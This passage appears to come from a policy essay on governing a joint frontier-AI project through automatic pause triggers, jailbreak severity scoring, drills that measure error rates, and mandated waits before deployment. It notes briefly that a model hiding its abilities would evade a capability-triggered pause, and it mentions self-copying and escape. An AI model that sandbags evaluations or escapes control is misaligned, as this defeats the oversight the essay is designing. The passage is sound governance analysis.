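A council can also decide in advance what will trigger a pause. It would set a threshold, such as a score on a test of a model's ability to copy itself, and the training run would stop automatically when a model reached it. No official could then delay the pause out of caution or order one to punish a member state. However, whoever maintains the test could abuse that role, and a model that hid its abilities would not trigger the pause.

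The members would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic concluded after the June order that developers and governments had no common standard for judging a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account, the technique behind the June order would have scored low on the first of these. People still have to assign the scores, so such a system can't trigger a cutoff in seconds. But the members could agree in advance which scores call for a shutdown, which would leave them less to argue about in an emergency.

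Rehearsals would speed up the council's decisions by showing which governments are slow to answer and why. They may be more valuable for providing the numbers needed to apply the rule. The organizers could present the executive and the council with the same simulated alarms, some representing real emergencies and some false, and count the mistakes each makes.

Suppose the executive gets four out of 20 alarms wrong in drills. The observed error rate is 20%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Twenty drills could still justify delegating a pause, because that whole range is well below 95%, the error rate at which delegation stops being worthwhile. For launching an attack that threshold is 6.8%, which falls inside the range, so the drills could not justify delegating it. Drills also measure honest mistakes far better than abuse, because an executive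 who knows that the members are watching has a strong reason to behave well.

### Waits set in advance

A scheduled wait gives the council time because everyone stops at a known point. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants laws that impose such speed limits.

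Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive pressure and reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will delay it again if it is not satisfied with its safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A joint project would face the same pressure if its rivals did not wait.

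The waits may slow AI less than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy an extra year or two. The result comes from a single model, and its assumptions about how much AI speeds up research are disputed.

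A fixed period for discussion each time a new model arrives matters more to a council than the total delay. Even 14 days would have covered NATO's ten-day dispute over Türkiye, and 60 days would leave time for tests, a written report and a second meeting. The members could then decide on each new stage themselves without adding further delay. A waiting period doesn't help with a theft or an escape, which can happen at any point during it, and the new model's weights are already worth stealing while the council deliberates.

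A long wait for safety testing can also hinder the response to an emergency. If a harmful model were already loose, the project's newest system might be the best defense, but the rules would forbid using it until the wait ended. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the AI researcher annawang (2026) proposes a wait that starts at ten days and might grow to 90, with an exception for such emergencies. An auditor could release one named version of a model early, for use only against a specific incident, and a standards or legislative body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

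The exception delegates a power to loosen a safeguard, which is normally the wrong kind to delegate because a mistake can do so much harm. Restricting it to one version and one incident limits the harm, if someone can ensure that the model does nothing else. Founders who copied the exception would also have to decide what happens if the reviewing body misses its deadline. With an untested model running, it is safer to let the permission lapse, unless the model is by then the only thing holding off the attack.
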